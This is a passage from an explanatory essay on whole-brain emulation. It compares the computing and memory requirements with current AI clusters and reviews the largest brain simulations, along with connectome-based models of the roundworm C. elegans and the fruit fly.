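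AI clusters have grown much faster than this, largely because companies have spent more on them. In 2023 Google used 50,944 of its own chips in a cluster with a peak of just over 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The following year the AI company xAI assembled Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. This tenfold gain came from using twice as many chips and choosing a far more expensive chip that was about five times as fast, not from a year's improvement in manufacturing. If an H100 costs $30,000, the chips alone cost $3 billion. Companies have built larger clusters since, but spending cannot outgrow the rest of the economy indefinitely, so it would be a mistake to project this growth for decades as if it were a trend in technology.

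The AI clusters' peak speeds are for 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 64-bit numbers used to measure El Capitan's speed. The lower precision probably matters little for simulating synapses. Carlsmith guesses that eight bits would be enough, since neural signals are too noisy to carry more. Equations for ion channels may need greater precision, in which case a cluster would run them more slowly than its 16-bit peak speed.

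### What a large cluster could run

The table below compares Colossus, as it was in 2024, with the roadmap's requirements for a human brain. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the whole cluster has 8 petabytes (8 × 10¹⁵ bytes).

| Level of detail | FLOP/s for real time | Time to run one simulated second | Memory, in petabytes | Clusters needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 0.00001 seconds | 0.05 | under 1 |
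| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ | 0.01–0.1 seconds | 8 | 1 |
| Ion channels and currents | 10²² | 100 seconds | 10 | about 1 |
| Small molecules in cells | 10²⁵ | 28 hours | 1,000 | 125 |
| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 12 days | 10,000 | 1,250 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 4 months | 100,000 | 12,500 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 300 years | 1 million | 125,000 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁵ years | 3 × 10¹¹ | 40 billion |

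A cluster ten times as large would cut each time to a tenth. In principle, existing machines have enough arithmetic speed for spiking neurons and come within a factor of 100 for ion channels. The next level down, which includes the chemistry of each cell, is out of reach. Current computers can therefore reach only the middle of the range that most participants in the roadmap's poll thought likely.

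An emulation that runs 100 times slower than real time may still be useful for testing whether a few seconds of brain activity look right. But it would take a century to simulate a year, so it could hardly do a job or learn a language. Simulating the body and surroundings adds little to the computing required. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a complete body with soft tissue and several times that for convincing surroundings. A single H100 could roughly supply this at its peak.

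Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own calculation. They found that simulating a human brain with five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, and synapses that weaken or strengthen briefly with use, would require a cluster close to Colossus in capability. Their model leaves out long-term changes in the synapses, so the emulation could not form new memories.

### Why memory and communication run out first

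The times in the table are calculated as if every chip always had data to work on. In a brain model, chips usually have to wait for data, because each synapse needs a few bytes of data but only a few operations.

The roadmap allows eight bytes per synapse, four to record where it connects and four for its current state. At that rate, the 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses of the worked example take up 4.8 of El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, and a model that stored twice as much about each synapse would not fit. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a human-sized brain, storing the synapses would have taken about 10 petabytes, more than he had, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every step instead.

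Moving the data is harder than storing it. An H100's memory can hold ten billion synapses of eight bytes each. Updating them all once takes about 10¹¹ operations, which the chip could finish in 0.1 milliseconds at 10¹⁵ operations per second, just fast enough to run a clock-driven model in real time. But the chip can read only about 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so fetching the data takes 24 milliseconds. The model would run about 240 times slower than the brain. Faster arithmetic wouldn't help, because the arithmetic units would already be idle more than 99% of the time. A team could spread the synapses over 240 times as many chips, or switch to an event-driven program, which fetches only the synapses where a spike has arrived.

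More chips, however, mean more communication. A cortical neuron sends each spike to thousands of others, many of them on different chips, and a real-time simulation must deliver it within a fraction of a millisecond. The chips must then wait for the slowest message before continuing. Zanichelli and colleagues cite studies from 2014 and 2020 that found communication between processors to be a bottleneck. The 2020 study found this for every type of neuron model it examined.

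Hardware trends have made both problems worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years arithmetic speed has tripled, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, that comes to a factor of about 59,000 for arithmetic, 110 for reading memory and 29 for the links. Sandberg and Bostrom had instead expected that computers would soon be able to store a detailed brain model and that running it fast enough would be harder.

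There are ways around this, because the trends reflect what most chip buyers have wanted. An accelerator can keep its memory on the chip, next to the arithmetic units, although it then has less memory. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) applies such accelerators to brain models. It cites an earlier special-purpose system, neuroAIx, that ran a standard model of a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) deals with creating all the connections, which the program has to do before the simulation can start. AI companies also have strong reasons to improve memory and links, since large AI models need both. Neuroscientists have only recently begun to use big GPU clusters, and most still work with one GPU or a few.

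### What the largest simulations achieved

Four simulations show how teams have divided their computing between the number of neurons and the detail of each.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, rat cortex (2015) | 31,000 | 37 million | 1,200 | IBM Blue Gene |
| Human-sized cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 79 | K computer |
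| Fudan University, human-sized brain (2023) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 14,012 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Fugaku |

The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram led in Switzerland, modelled about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, using neurons with realistic branches and ion channels. The team had no map of the wiring, so it recorded and traced a sample of neurons, filled the volume with copies and variants of them, and had a program place synapses where branches passed close together, in numbers that matched the available measurements. The model reproduced the results of some experiments that the team had not used to build it, including a shift between synchronised and irregular activity when the calcium level changed. This was good evidence that the statistical wiring resembled that of a typical rat. It could not show whether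 the model would reproduce anything a particular rat had learned, because the model did not contain any particular rat's wiring.

Markram wanted to simulate the human brain next. He estimated that a very detailed simulation would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and expected computers to reach that speed in time. In 2013 the European Union made his plan the core of the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists objected in an open letter, partly because they thought the plan was too narrow. The project then changed its leadership and gave up human brain simulation as its central aim. It had spent roughly €600 million when it ended in 2023. It had not produced a simulated human brain, but it left brain atlases, a shared computing platform for neuroscientists called EBRAINS, and neuromorphic machines such as SpiNNaker.

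The first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s had started work a year before the project closed. The computing power Markram asked for therefore became available roughly when he expected, but the project did not produce the simulation. This is fairly good evidence that computing did not limit the project, though the evidence would be stronger if the project had kept its original aim and tried to use such a machine.

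The two models of human size come from Japan and China. Both use integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up incoming signals, leak some of the total, and fire when it passes a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the cerebellum model built by Yamazaki and colleagues, who set the density of each cell type from anatomical studies and drew the connections from bell-shaped probability curves. The small number of synapses per neuron is partly realistic, because most cells in the cerebellum have only a handful of inputs. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. The team compared its resting activity with measured firing rates and tested a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. Neurons called Purkinje cells fired 50 to 80 times a second in the model, against 20 to 100 in various animals, a range wide enough that a rather inaccurate model could fall within it.

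The Fudan model took its structure from scans of living people, which show how dense the neurons are in each block of tissue three millimetres across and roughly how strongly the blocks connect. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Memory was probably the limit, because each GPU had 16 gigabytes, or less than five bytes per synapse across the whole machine, which left little room for more synapses or more detail in each. The model's 47.8 trillion synapses are less than half the low estimate of 100 trillion for a whole human brain.

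Lu and colleagues, who built the Fudan model, tuned it until its activity resembled a functional MRI scan, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Across the cortex, the model's activity and the scan had a correlation of 0.75. The model's predictions of how people would rate the emotional content of pictures had a correlation of 0.66 with their actual ratings. These are weak tests of an emulation because the team had already tuned the model to the scans, and because a great many different wirings could produce the same scan. Each point in a scan combines the activity of tens of thousands of neurons or more over several seconds.

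The most detailed large simulation so far is of the mouse cortex. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) and the Allen Institute, an American research organisation, announced it in November 2025. Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes neurons with tree-like branches, divided into many compartments, each with its own ion flows and changing voltage. The simulation covers 86 regions of the cortex at rest, not performing a task. One second of activity took at most 32 seconds to compute, according to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*, a short summary of the work.

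If that speed is right, it gives a rough check on the roadmap. At its full 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, Fugaku could do 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations in 32 seconds. A human brain has about 9,600 times as many neurons as this model, so simulating it in the same way would take about 10²³ operations per simulated second. That is about ten times the roadmap's figure for the ion-channel level, which was reached by a quite different method. The higher estimate is probably too high, because no simulation uses a machine's full speed.

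Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that simulations as large as a monkey brain now seem technically within reach, but that running a model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate. Making one biologically realistic would take much more experimental data and model building. Computing is even less of a limit for smaller brains, since a single GPU can now run a model of the whole fruit fly brain.

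Researchers need computing power both to run a model and to fit its unknown properties to recordings. Fitting means running the model again and again with different settings. Zanichelli and colleagues leave it out of their estimates because the amount of computation varies too much to predict, but it could be large. If a model runs 100 times slower than real time, replaying a ten-minute recording takes almost 17 hours, and a thousand attempts take nearly two years. Computing could therefore delay a project even if the finished model would run easily on the available computers. Lu and colleagues reduced the computation needed for fitting by first tuning a network of 0.2 billion neurons.

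### If molecules matter

The strongest argument that computing will be the limit is that a faithful copy of the brain may need molecular detail. Learning depends on intricate chemistry inside neurons, much of which biologists do not understand, and some researchers think the chemistry itself computes. Carlsmith lists estimates of 10²¹ operations per second from proteins and from microtubules, the tiny tubes that stiffen a cell. Markram estimated that simulating the human brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. Stephen Larson, who works on a computer model of the roundworm, told Carlsmith that nobody yet knows how far one can simplify a neuron, so planners should use the most conservative estimates.

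Simulating every atom is far beyond present machines. Molecular dynamics, the standard method, repeatedly calculates the forces on each atom and moves it a tiny distance. Zanichelli and colleagues report that typical runs cover less than a microsecond of a channel's activity, and that even powerful hardware extends this to only a few microseconds. A channel can take milliseconds or seconds to open or to respond to a chemical. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron in this way for long enough to see it work.

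Carlsmith replies that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can leave out the molecules behind them. Much of the chemistry is also slow. The roadmap's estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP/s assumes that every small molecule's concentration is updated 10,000 times a second. If ten updates a second were enough, the estimate would fall to 10²² FLOP/s, the same as for the ion-channel level. Simulating the molecules would still require 1,000 petabytes of memory, so memory would be a bigger obstacle than speed.

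Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Sandberg calculated that the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can therefore perform at most about 10²² irreversible operations per second. The 10⁴³ FLOP/s for single molecules must consist almost entirely of work that the brain does not do, such as tracking the exact position of each molecule. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, since a computer might need many operations to imitate one of the brain's. But it makes the highest figures in the table implausible as requirements for intelligence.

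Researchers have already shown that a simpler model can replace a detailed one. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to predict when a detailed model of a cortical neuron would fire, and the network ran about 2,000 times faster than that model. By Carlsmith's rough figures, this would reduce the computing needed for a whole brain from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. However, the network is only as accurate as the detailed model it learned from, so researchers still had to get the biology right in that model first.

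Nearly every way of reducing the computing needed requires biologists to find a simpler rule and test it on living cells, perhaps separately for each kind of neuron. In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute estimated that emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data centre and was probably a few decades away. It added that even with vastly more computing, researchers would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release.

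## The roundworm, whose wiring has been known since 1986

Modellers of the roundworm *C. elegans* have had a wiring map and enough computing power for decades. John White and his colleagues published the map, called a connectome, in 1986. Asimov Press estimates that a single chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm has only 302 neurons. Yet nobody has built a model that behaves like a living worm across its normal range of activities and keeps doing so when an experimenter disturbs it.

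### How White's group made the map

White's group photographed thin sections of worm with an electron microscope and first tried to trace the neurons with a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the computer, which had only 64 kilobytes of memory and 22 megabytes of storage, was inadequate for the task. The group therefore printed the photographs and followed each neuron from print to print with coloured pens. The project took 15 years and, by a recent estimate, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let electric current flow directly between two neurons.

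White's group combined sections from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male, so no single worm had exactly this wiring. A large gap also remained in the ventral cord, a bundle of neurons along the worm's underside, until *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) combined the original data with new microscopy. In 2019 another team published maps of the whole animal for both sexes and estimated the strength of each synapse from the number of consecutive sections it spanned.

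Researchers now have about ten complete maps, including some of younger worms, so they can compare individual animals. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ even between adult hermaphrodites of the same age, although largely the same neurons touch each other. Modellers have to decide whether these differences matter, and they can't do so from the maps alone.

### What the wiring leaves out

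A simple textbook equation for the voltage V of neuron j shows which quantities a modeller needs:

C_j × dV_j/dt = g_j(E_j − V_j) + Σ w_ij S(V_i) + Σ k_ij(V_i − V_j) + P_j

The left side is the neuron's capacity to store charge, C, times the rate at which its voltage changes. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards its resting value, E, at a rate that depends on how leaky the cell's membrane is (g). The second term adds up the input from chemical synapses. S is the amount of transmitter that neuron i releases at a given voltage, and w is the effect on neuron j, positive if the synapse excites and negative if it inhibits. The third term is the current through gap junctions, and P stands for chemical signals that arrive from outside the synapses. A connectome shows which of the w's and k's are zero. The number and size of the synapses give a rough idea of how large the nonzero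 w's are, but not their signs. C, g, E, S and P have to come from other experiments.

Modellers often guess whether a synapse excites or inhibits from the genes that the two neurons use, but the guess can be wrong. For example, the sensory neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule.

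The electrical properties of individual neurons are harder to measure. Most worm neurons seem to respond with gradual changes in voltage, and only a few fire spikes, so modellers cannot use a standard model of a spiking neuron. The accurate way to measure these properties is patch clamping, in which a researcher attaches an electrode to the cell. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a 2025 article by a researcher who works on such simulations, puts the practical limit at about three neurons at once. Patch clamping a worm's neurons also requires holding the worm still and cutting through its tough outer layer.

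Gap junctions appear in the connectome, but electron microscope images often don't show them clearly, so the maps are incomplete. Neuropeptides are the largest omission. Worm genes encode more than 300 of them and about 150 receptors, and laboratories have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. A peptide can drift through the fluid between cells to a neuron that has no synapse with the one that released it. Some peptides act within seconds and others over hours. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides.

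### Exciting one neuron at a time

Researchers can measure a neuron's effects directly, rather than infer them from its anatomy, by exciting it and recording how other neurons respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did this for most of the neurons in the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They needed an engineered worm. *TWISP*, the paper that describes the strain, explains that the usual combinations of light-activated proteins and activity sensors suit this work poorly. Each of the worm's neurons carries a protein that excites the cell under purple light, a second that glows when calcium rises (a sign of activity), and coloured markers that help identify the cell.

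The team held each worm still and awake under a microscope. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a 0.3- or 0.5-second pulse of light at a spot the size of one neuron and recorded the calcium signals of the others. They repeated this in 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each and averaged the results. The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons (counting A's effect on B and B's effect on A separately), which is 66% of all possible pairs in the head and about a quarter of the 90,902 pairs in the whole worm. The team measured some pairs 59 times and others only once.

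Of the measured pairs, 1,310, or 6%, passed a strict statistical test for an effect. Some of the other 94% may also affect each other, because the team used a separate test for the absence of an effect, and many pairs passed neither. An effect can travel through intermediate neurons, and the shortest wired path between two neurons that passed the first test averaged 2.1 steps.

To find out how well the connectome predicts these effects, Randi and colleagues built a model from it. They took the strengths of the synapses from the wiring maps and their signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity, and made conventional assumptions about timing. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, and pairs with a larger predicted effect tended to have a larger measured one. But the model's R² was below 0, which means it predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately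 than guessing the average for every pair would have.

The team then used a program to find the signs and strengths that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections that the map lacked. Agreement improved but remained poor, so wrong guesses about signs and strengths could not fully explain the mismatch. Signals outside the synapses accounted for some of the remainder. In 18 mutant worms that could not release most of their neuropeptides normally, predictions from the wiring were somewhat better, though still bad. The team also found 53 pairs of neurons in which one affected the other in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, which suggests that these neurons communicate entirely outside synapses. One neuron, RID, strongly excited three types of neuron, although the only wired paths to them take two or three steps and run through synapses that appear in one of four connectomes.

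Part of the mismatch may come from the model, whose assumptions about timing and response could be wrong. The worms' signals may also differ from those of normal worms. After the drug treatment that the experiment requires, the engineered strain crawls at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for a normal worm. But some discrepancies do not depend on any model. Many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no effect. The measured effects also predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better than either the synapse counts or the wiring-based model did.

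### What the worm models reproduced

Researchers began trying to model the worm long before anyone could make such measurements. In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University published a model of the worm's movement circuits that responded to a virtual poke on the head. The team did not know the electrical properties of the connections, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. As with the Fudan model and its brain scans, very different values could have given the same result.

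OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, tried to do better by starting from the worm's biology. Its model neurons range from simple ones to detailed ones with ion channels, and they drive the muscles of a simulated body in fluid. Researchers had patch-clamp recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed values for the rest from related channels in other species. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that supports brain emulation, the project also used search programs to adjust the speed of the channels until they matched published recordings. The model crawls in a basic way. In the version its developers described in 2018, signals passed from the neurons to the body but not back, so the model worm could not react to what it touched or smelled.

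The 2024 model BAAIWorm, from a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, closes that loop. It senses a chemical in simulated surroundings and zigzags towards it, using a body with 96 muscles. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the team set its values:

| Part of the model | Where its values came from |
|---|---|
| 136 neurons, divided into compartments under two micrometres long | Published cell shapes |
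| Ion channels (14 types) | Matched to patch-clamp recordings of five neurons, then extended to the others by functional group |
| Position of the connections | The connectome |
| Strength and sign of the connections | Fitted until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings |

The team compared how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons was correlated in the model and in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a moderate fit, and the team had tuned the connections to produce it. When they removed the synapses or gap junctions, the model worm could no longer move forward properly. This shows that the model depends on its wiring, but is weak evidence that a real worm uses each connection in the same way. The model also lacks more than half of the worm's neurons and performs only one behaviour.

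Other researchers have left out the biological detail and trained artificial neural networks on recordings alone. Simeon and colleagues pooled calcium recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Prediction improved steadily with more data. If that trend continues, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would have learned only which patterns of activity tend to follow others, and it might wrongly predict what happens when someone excites a neuron.

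### The proposal to measure every neuron

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, proposed to collect the missing data systematically. For each neuron they want an input–output function, a rule that gives the neuron's activity from the animal's state and the recent activity of every cell that influences the neuron, through synapses or otherwise. With 302 such rules and a simulated body, a computer could simulate the worm without modelling each ion channel and peptide separately. As a test, they suggest that a group of perhaps 1,000 simulated worms should respond to any stimulation as a group of real worms does, with the same variety. They leave out learning because their recordings would last only minutes.

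Haspel and colleagues would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of carrying a light-activated protein, so that a simple flash excites a different random set of neurons in each worm. By the binomial formula, 13% of the worms would have no such neuron and could serve as controls, and 72% would have one, two or three (Haspel and colleagues put this at about 80%). The worms, chemically paralysed, would flow through narrow channels to a microscope that films ten at a time. The researchers would then preserve some of them and map their wiring and molecules with expansion microscopy, which would provide the activity, wiring and chemistry of the same worms for the first time.

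One microscope could process about 50,000 worms a year. Based on the figures above, it would excite each neuron on its own about 45 times a year while recording the rest, which is ample. But it would excite any particular pair of neurons, without a third, only about once in three years. The team would therefore need several microscopes, or a model that can infer the effect of a pair from other combinations.

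Haspel and colleagues estimate that they need about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. They convert this to 250 days, but it is 250 hours. They stress that the figure is uncertain, and elsewhere in the paper they expect to need many thousands of hours. In their trial on a simulated network of 100 neurons, artificially exciting neurons improved the predictions far more than recording for longer. This is a reason to doubt that passive recordings will ever be enough, however many worms are recorded.

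Zanichelli and colleagues could find no budget figures or funding proposal for the project, and in September 2025 no organisation was dedicated to the work. Boyden and Kording (2025), two of the project's leaders, made the case for it again in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*. They argued that methods for mapping, exciting and recording all work at the scale of the whole worm, but that the existing data sets are too small and come from different animals. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory at MIT, is working towards a digital brain based on small animals, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* This work is preparation for the experiment, and the full set of measurements does not yet exist.

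Haspel and colleagues hope to use the worm to find a rule that predicts a neuron's input–output function from its wiring and molecules, and then to apply it to brains that researchers can map but not fully record. They do not expect to repeat the experiment in large animals, because a mouse's 70 million neurons form about 5 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs, some 50 billion times as many as the worm's.

### Is understanding the limit?

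Sceptics of brain emulation often cite the worm. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 2011 review noting that the wiring and sufficient computing power had both been available for 25 years. Sceptics argue that if modellers cannot emulate 302 neurons with a complete map, they must not understand how neurons work, and larger computers and finer scans will not help with the human brain's 86 billion.

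One reply is that hardly anyone tried. OpenWorm is a loose network of contributors with little funding. In May 2026 John White gave it his share of a scientific prize he had won with three other researchers, and *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* (2026) calls this the largest single gift in the project's history. Nemaload, a project to excite and record the neurons of living worms, was largely the work of one researcher, David Dalrymple. In 2011 he wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020, but he gave up in 2012. Many laboratories do study the worm, but their grants mostly fund narrower questions.

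This explains part of the delay, but I don't think money explains all of it, and neither do the people who worked on the problem.

 

The tools were missing too. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, the calcium sensors that became standard date from 2013 to 2015, and the coloured markers that identify each neuron arrived in 2021. With more money, OpenWorm could have hired more modellers in 2013, but they would have had no measurements to fit. Haspel and colleagues conclude that data limited the project all along. The data were unusually hard to collect because a crawling worm bends into loops and swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second. The best recordings still capture only about half of its neurons at once.

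The worm is good evidence against the idea that a wiring map and a fast computer are enough. It is weaker evidence that theory is the obstacle, because nobody has yet tested whether theorists would still fail with a full set of measurements. The atlas offers the sceptics some support, since the wiring predicted the measured effects poorly even after the team had fitted every sign and strength. Biologists also don't know whether a model must represent separate compartments within a neuron, or whether data pooled from many worms can describe any one of them. These gaps in understanding affect which data are worth collecting.

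The result may not carry over to larger brains. Neuropeptides can spread quickly through an animal one millimetre long, but Randi and colleagues suggest that they may be slower or weaker over the distances in a mammal's brain, in which case wiring would predict more there than in the worm. But mammals also have many more types of neuron and learn far more, which could make wiring less predictive. The proposed experiment would at least separate the two explanations for the worm itself. If a model fitted to thousands of hours of stimulation still drifted away from the behaviour of living worms, a shortage of data could no longer explain the failure.

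## What whole-brain maps of the fruit fly and larval zebrafish can predict

The worm's wiring turned out to be a poor guide to how its neurons affect one another, but results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024, a model built on little more than the fly's wiring map correctly predicted the results of most of the experiments its makers could check, though how encouraging this is depends on which experiments they were.

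### How software and people mapped the fly

The map came from FlyWire, a consortium of fly laboratories and volunteers. Another team had photographed thin sections of one adult female's brain and made the images public. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, FlyWire's software realigned the images and traced every neuron, and people then corrected its mistakes. At first, fly researchers mostly corrected the neurons they were studying. Teams at Princeton and Cambridge later did most of the rest, with help from volunteers. The corrections took about 33 person-years, or about 28 minutes for each of the 139,255 neurons at 2,000 working hours a year. When the consortium checked 826 neurons a second time, the original versions scored 99.2% for accuracy by volume.

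The map is less complete for connections than for neurons. Software detected about 130 million synapses in the images. Of these, 94% have their sending side attached to a proofread neuron, but only 45% have their receiving side attached, because most receiving sites are on fine twigs that nobody has reattached to their neurons. The finished map therefore has 54.5 million synapses, about 42% of those detected. If the losses are spread evenly, the relative strengths of connections stay the same, but weak connections can be missed. A connection with five actual synapses would show about two, and analysts often ignore connections with fewer than five because many are software errors. The map also lacks electrical synapses because the images are too coarse to show them.

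FlyWire's map ends at the neck, but the motor neurons that move a fly's legs and wings are in its nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord. Nobody could therefore follow a signal from the eye to a leg muscle within this one animal. Two later maps include both the brain and the cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of a male, which took seven electron microscopes 13 months to image. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) describes a map of a female, made with the help of 155 proofreaders.

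| Map | Neurons | Proofreading, person-years | Minutes per neuron | Synapses with both neurons identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire, female brain | 139,255 | 33 | 28 | 42% |
| Female brain and cord | 155,916 | 38.6 | 30 | 18% |
| Male brain and cord | 166,691 | 44 | 32 | 40% |

Human work per neuron has not fallen from one map to the next. The comparison is rough because the three projects used different microscopes and standards of completeness, but mapping a fly nervous system still seems to take a few dozen person-years.

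Comparing maps shows how well one fly's wiring describes another's. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Connections of more than ten synapses usually appeared in both, but the number of synapses in a connection varied surprisingly, even between the two halves of one brain. One fly had almost twice as many cells as the other of the most common type in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and memory. Berg and colleagues matched most cell types between the sexes, but found 262 types only in the male and 69 only in females. A model built from one map should therefore do best on circuits with strong connections that all flies share, and worst on whatever a particular fly has learned.

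### Turning the map into a running model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made the simplest model they could from FlyWire's map. They used an earlier version with 127,400 neurons and gave every neuron the same equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, and g is the input it has recently received. Without input, v drifts back to its resting value, V_rest, of −52 millivolts (mV), at a pace set by T, which is 20 milliseconds. The input itself fades faster, at a pace set by τ, which is 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV, and ignores input for 2.2 milliseconds. Each neuron connected to it receives the spike 1.8 milliseconds later, and its g jumps by

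w = (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

The number of synapses comes from the map, and the sign comes from other software that uses the images to predict which transmitter each synapse releases. If most of a neuron's synapses seem to release GABA or glutamate, the model treats all of its output as inhibitory, and otherwise as excitatory. Shiu and colleagues took most of the other numbers from earlier research on flies, but they chose the 0.275 mV so that moderately strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube.

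Suppose a neuron at rest receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses. Its g jumps by 27.5 mV but decays before the voltage can rise that far. The equations give a peak voltage rise of 4.3 mV about nine milliseconds later, short of the 7 mV the neuron needs to fire. Two such spikes arriving together would be enough. Most connections have fewer than ten synapses, so a neuron usually fires only when many others excite it at nearly the same time.

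The model gives all neurons the same electrical properties and ignores their shapes. It leaves out neuropeptides, hunger and learning, and its neurons fire only when something excites them. Shiu and colleagues therefore did not trust its exact firing rates, and instead asked which neurons respond and whether a response rises or falls.

### The predictions about feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis. In the model, exciting the sugar-sensing neurons always activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations. This control rules out the possibility that any network of this size with the same mixture of strengths would have done as well.

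Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight can make MN9 fire. It was less accurate at predicting which neurons flies need for feeding. Experiments had found five types that flies need, but only three of these reduced MN9's firing by more than a fifth when silenced in the model.

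The largest test used flies in which red light switches on one type of neuron at a time. Of the 106 types tested, the model predicted that activating 11 would make the fly raise its proboscis, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. That makes 101 correct predictions, or 95%. However, only 14 types triggered the response, so predicting "no" every time would have been right 87% of the time. The better evidence is that the model identified ten of those 14 types with only one false positive.

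Some of the model's predictions were new. One group of taste neurons responds to low concentrations of salt, and researchers had thought that its activity attracts flies. The model predicted that it would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not stop feeding on strong sugar, and living flies behaved as predicted. The model also identified neurons that a fly should need to drink. The team silenced six of these in flies, and silencing reduced drinking for five of the six.

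Grooming gave a more independent test, since the team had set the model's one adjustable number using feeding. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active. The model identified the types of neuron already known to carry this signal. It also predicted that one group of touch neurons, with 103 synapses onto a cell called aBN1, would strongly excite it, and that another group, with 78, would not. Recordings from flies confirmed this. Counting direct connections would not have revealed the difference. In the model, it comes from three inhibitory neurons between the second group and aBN1.

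Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct. Excluding the 106 light-activation tests, where "no" was usually the right answer, 84% were correct.

The model's mistakes suggest what it leaves out. A neuron called Phantom triggers proboscis extension in flies but not in the model. Phantom appears to work by silencing another inhibitory neuron that holds back the feeding circuit. In the model that other neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also failed to predict that feeding depends on a neuron called Usnea. The team suspected that Usnea acts through a neuropeptide. They blocked a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, only in Usnea, and feeding fell as much as when they silenced the neuron.

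The predictions depended more on whether each synapse was excitatory or inhibitory than on its exact strength. Raising or lowering the effect of every synapse by 30% still left 85–88% of predictions correct. But when the team treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and false alarms in the light-activation tests rose from 1% to 16%. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, depending on the receptor at the synapse, and nobody can yet identify the receptor from the map.

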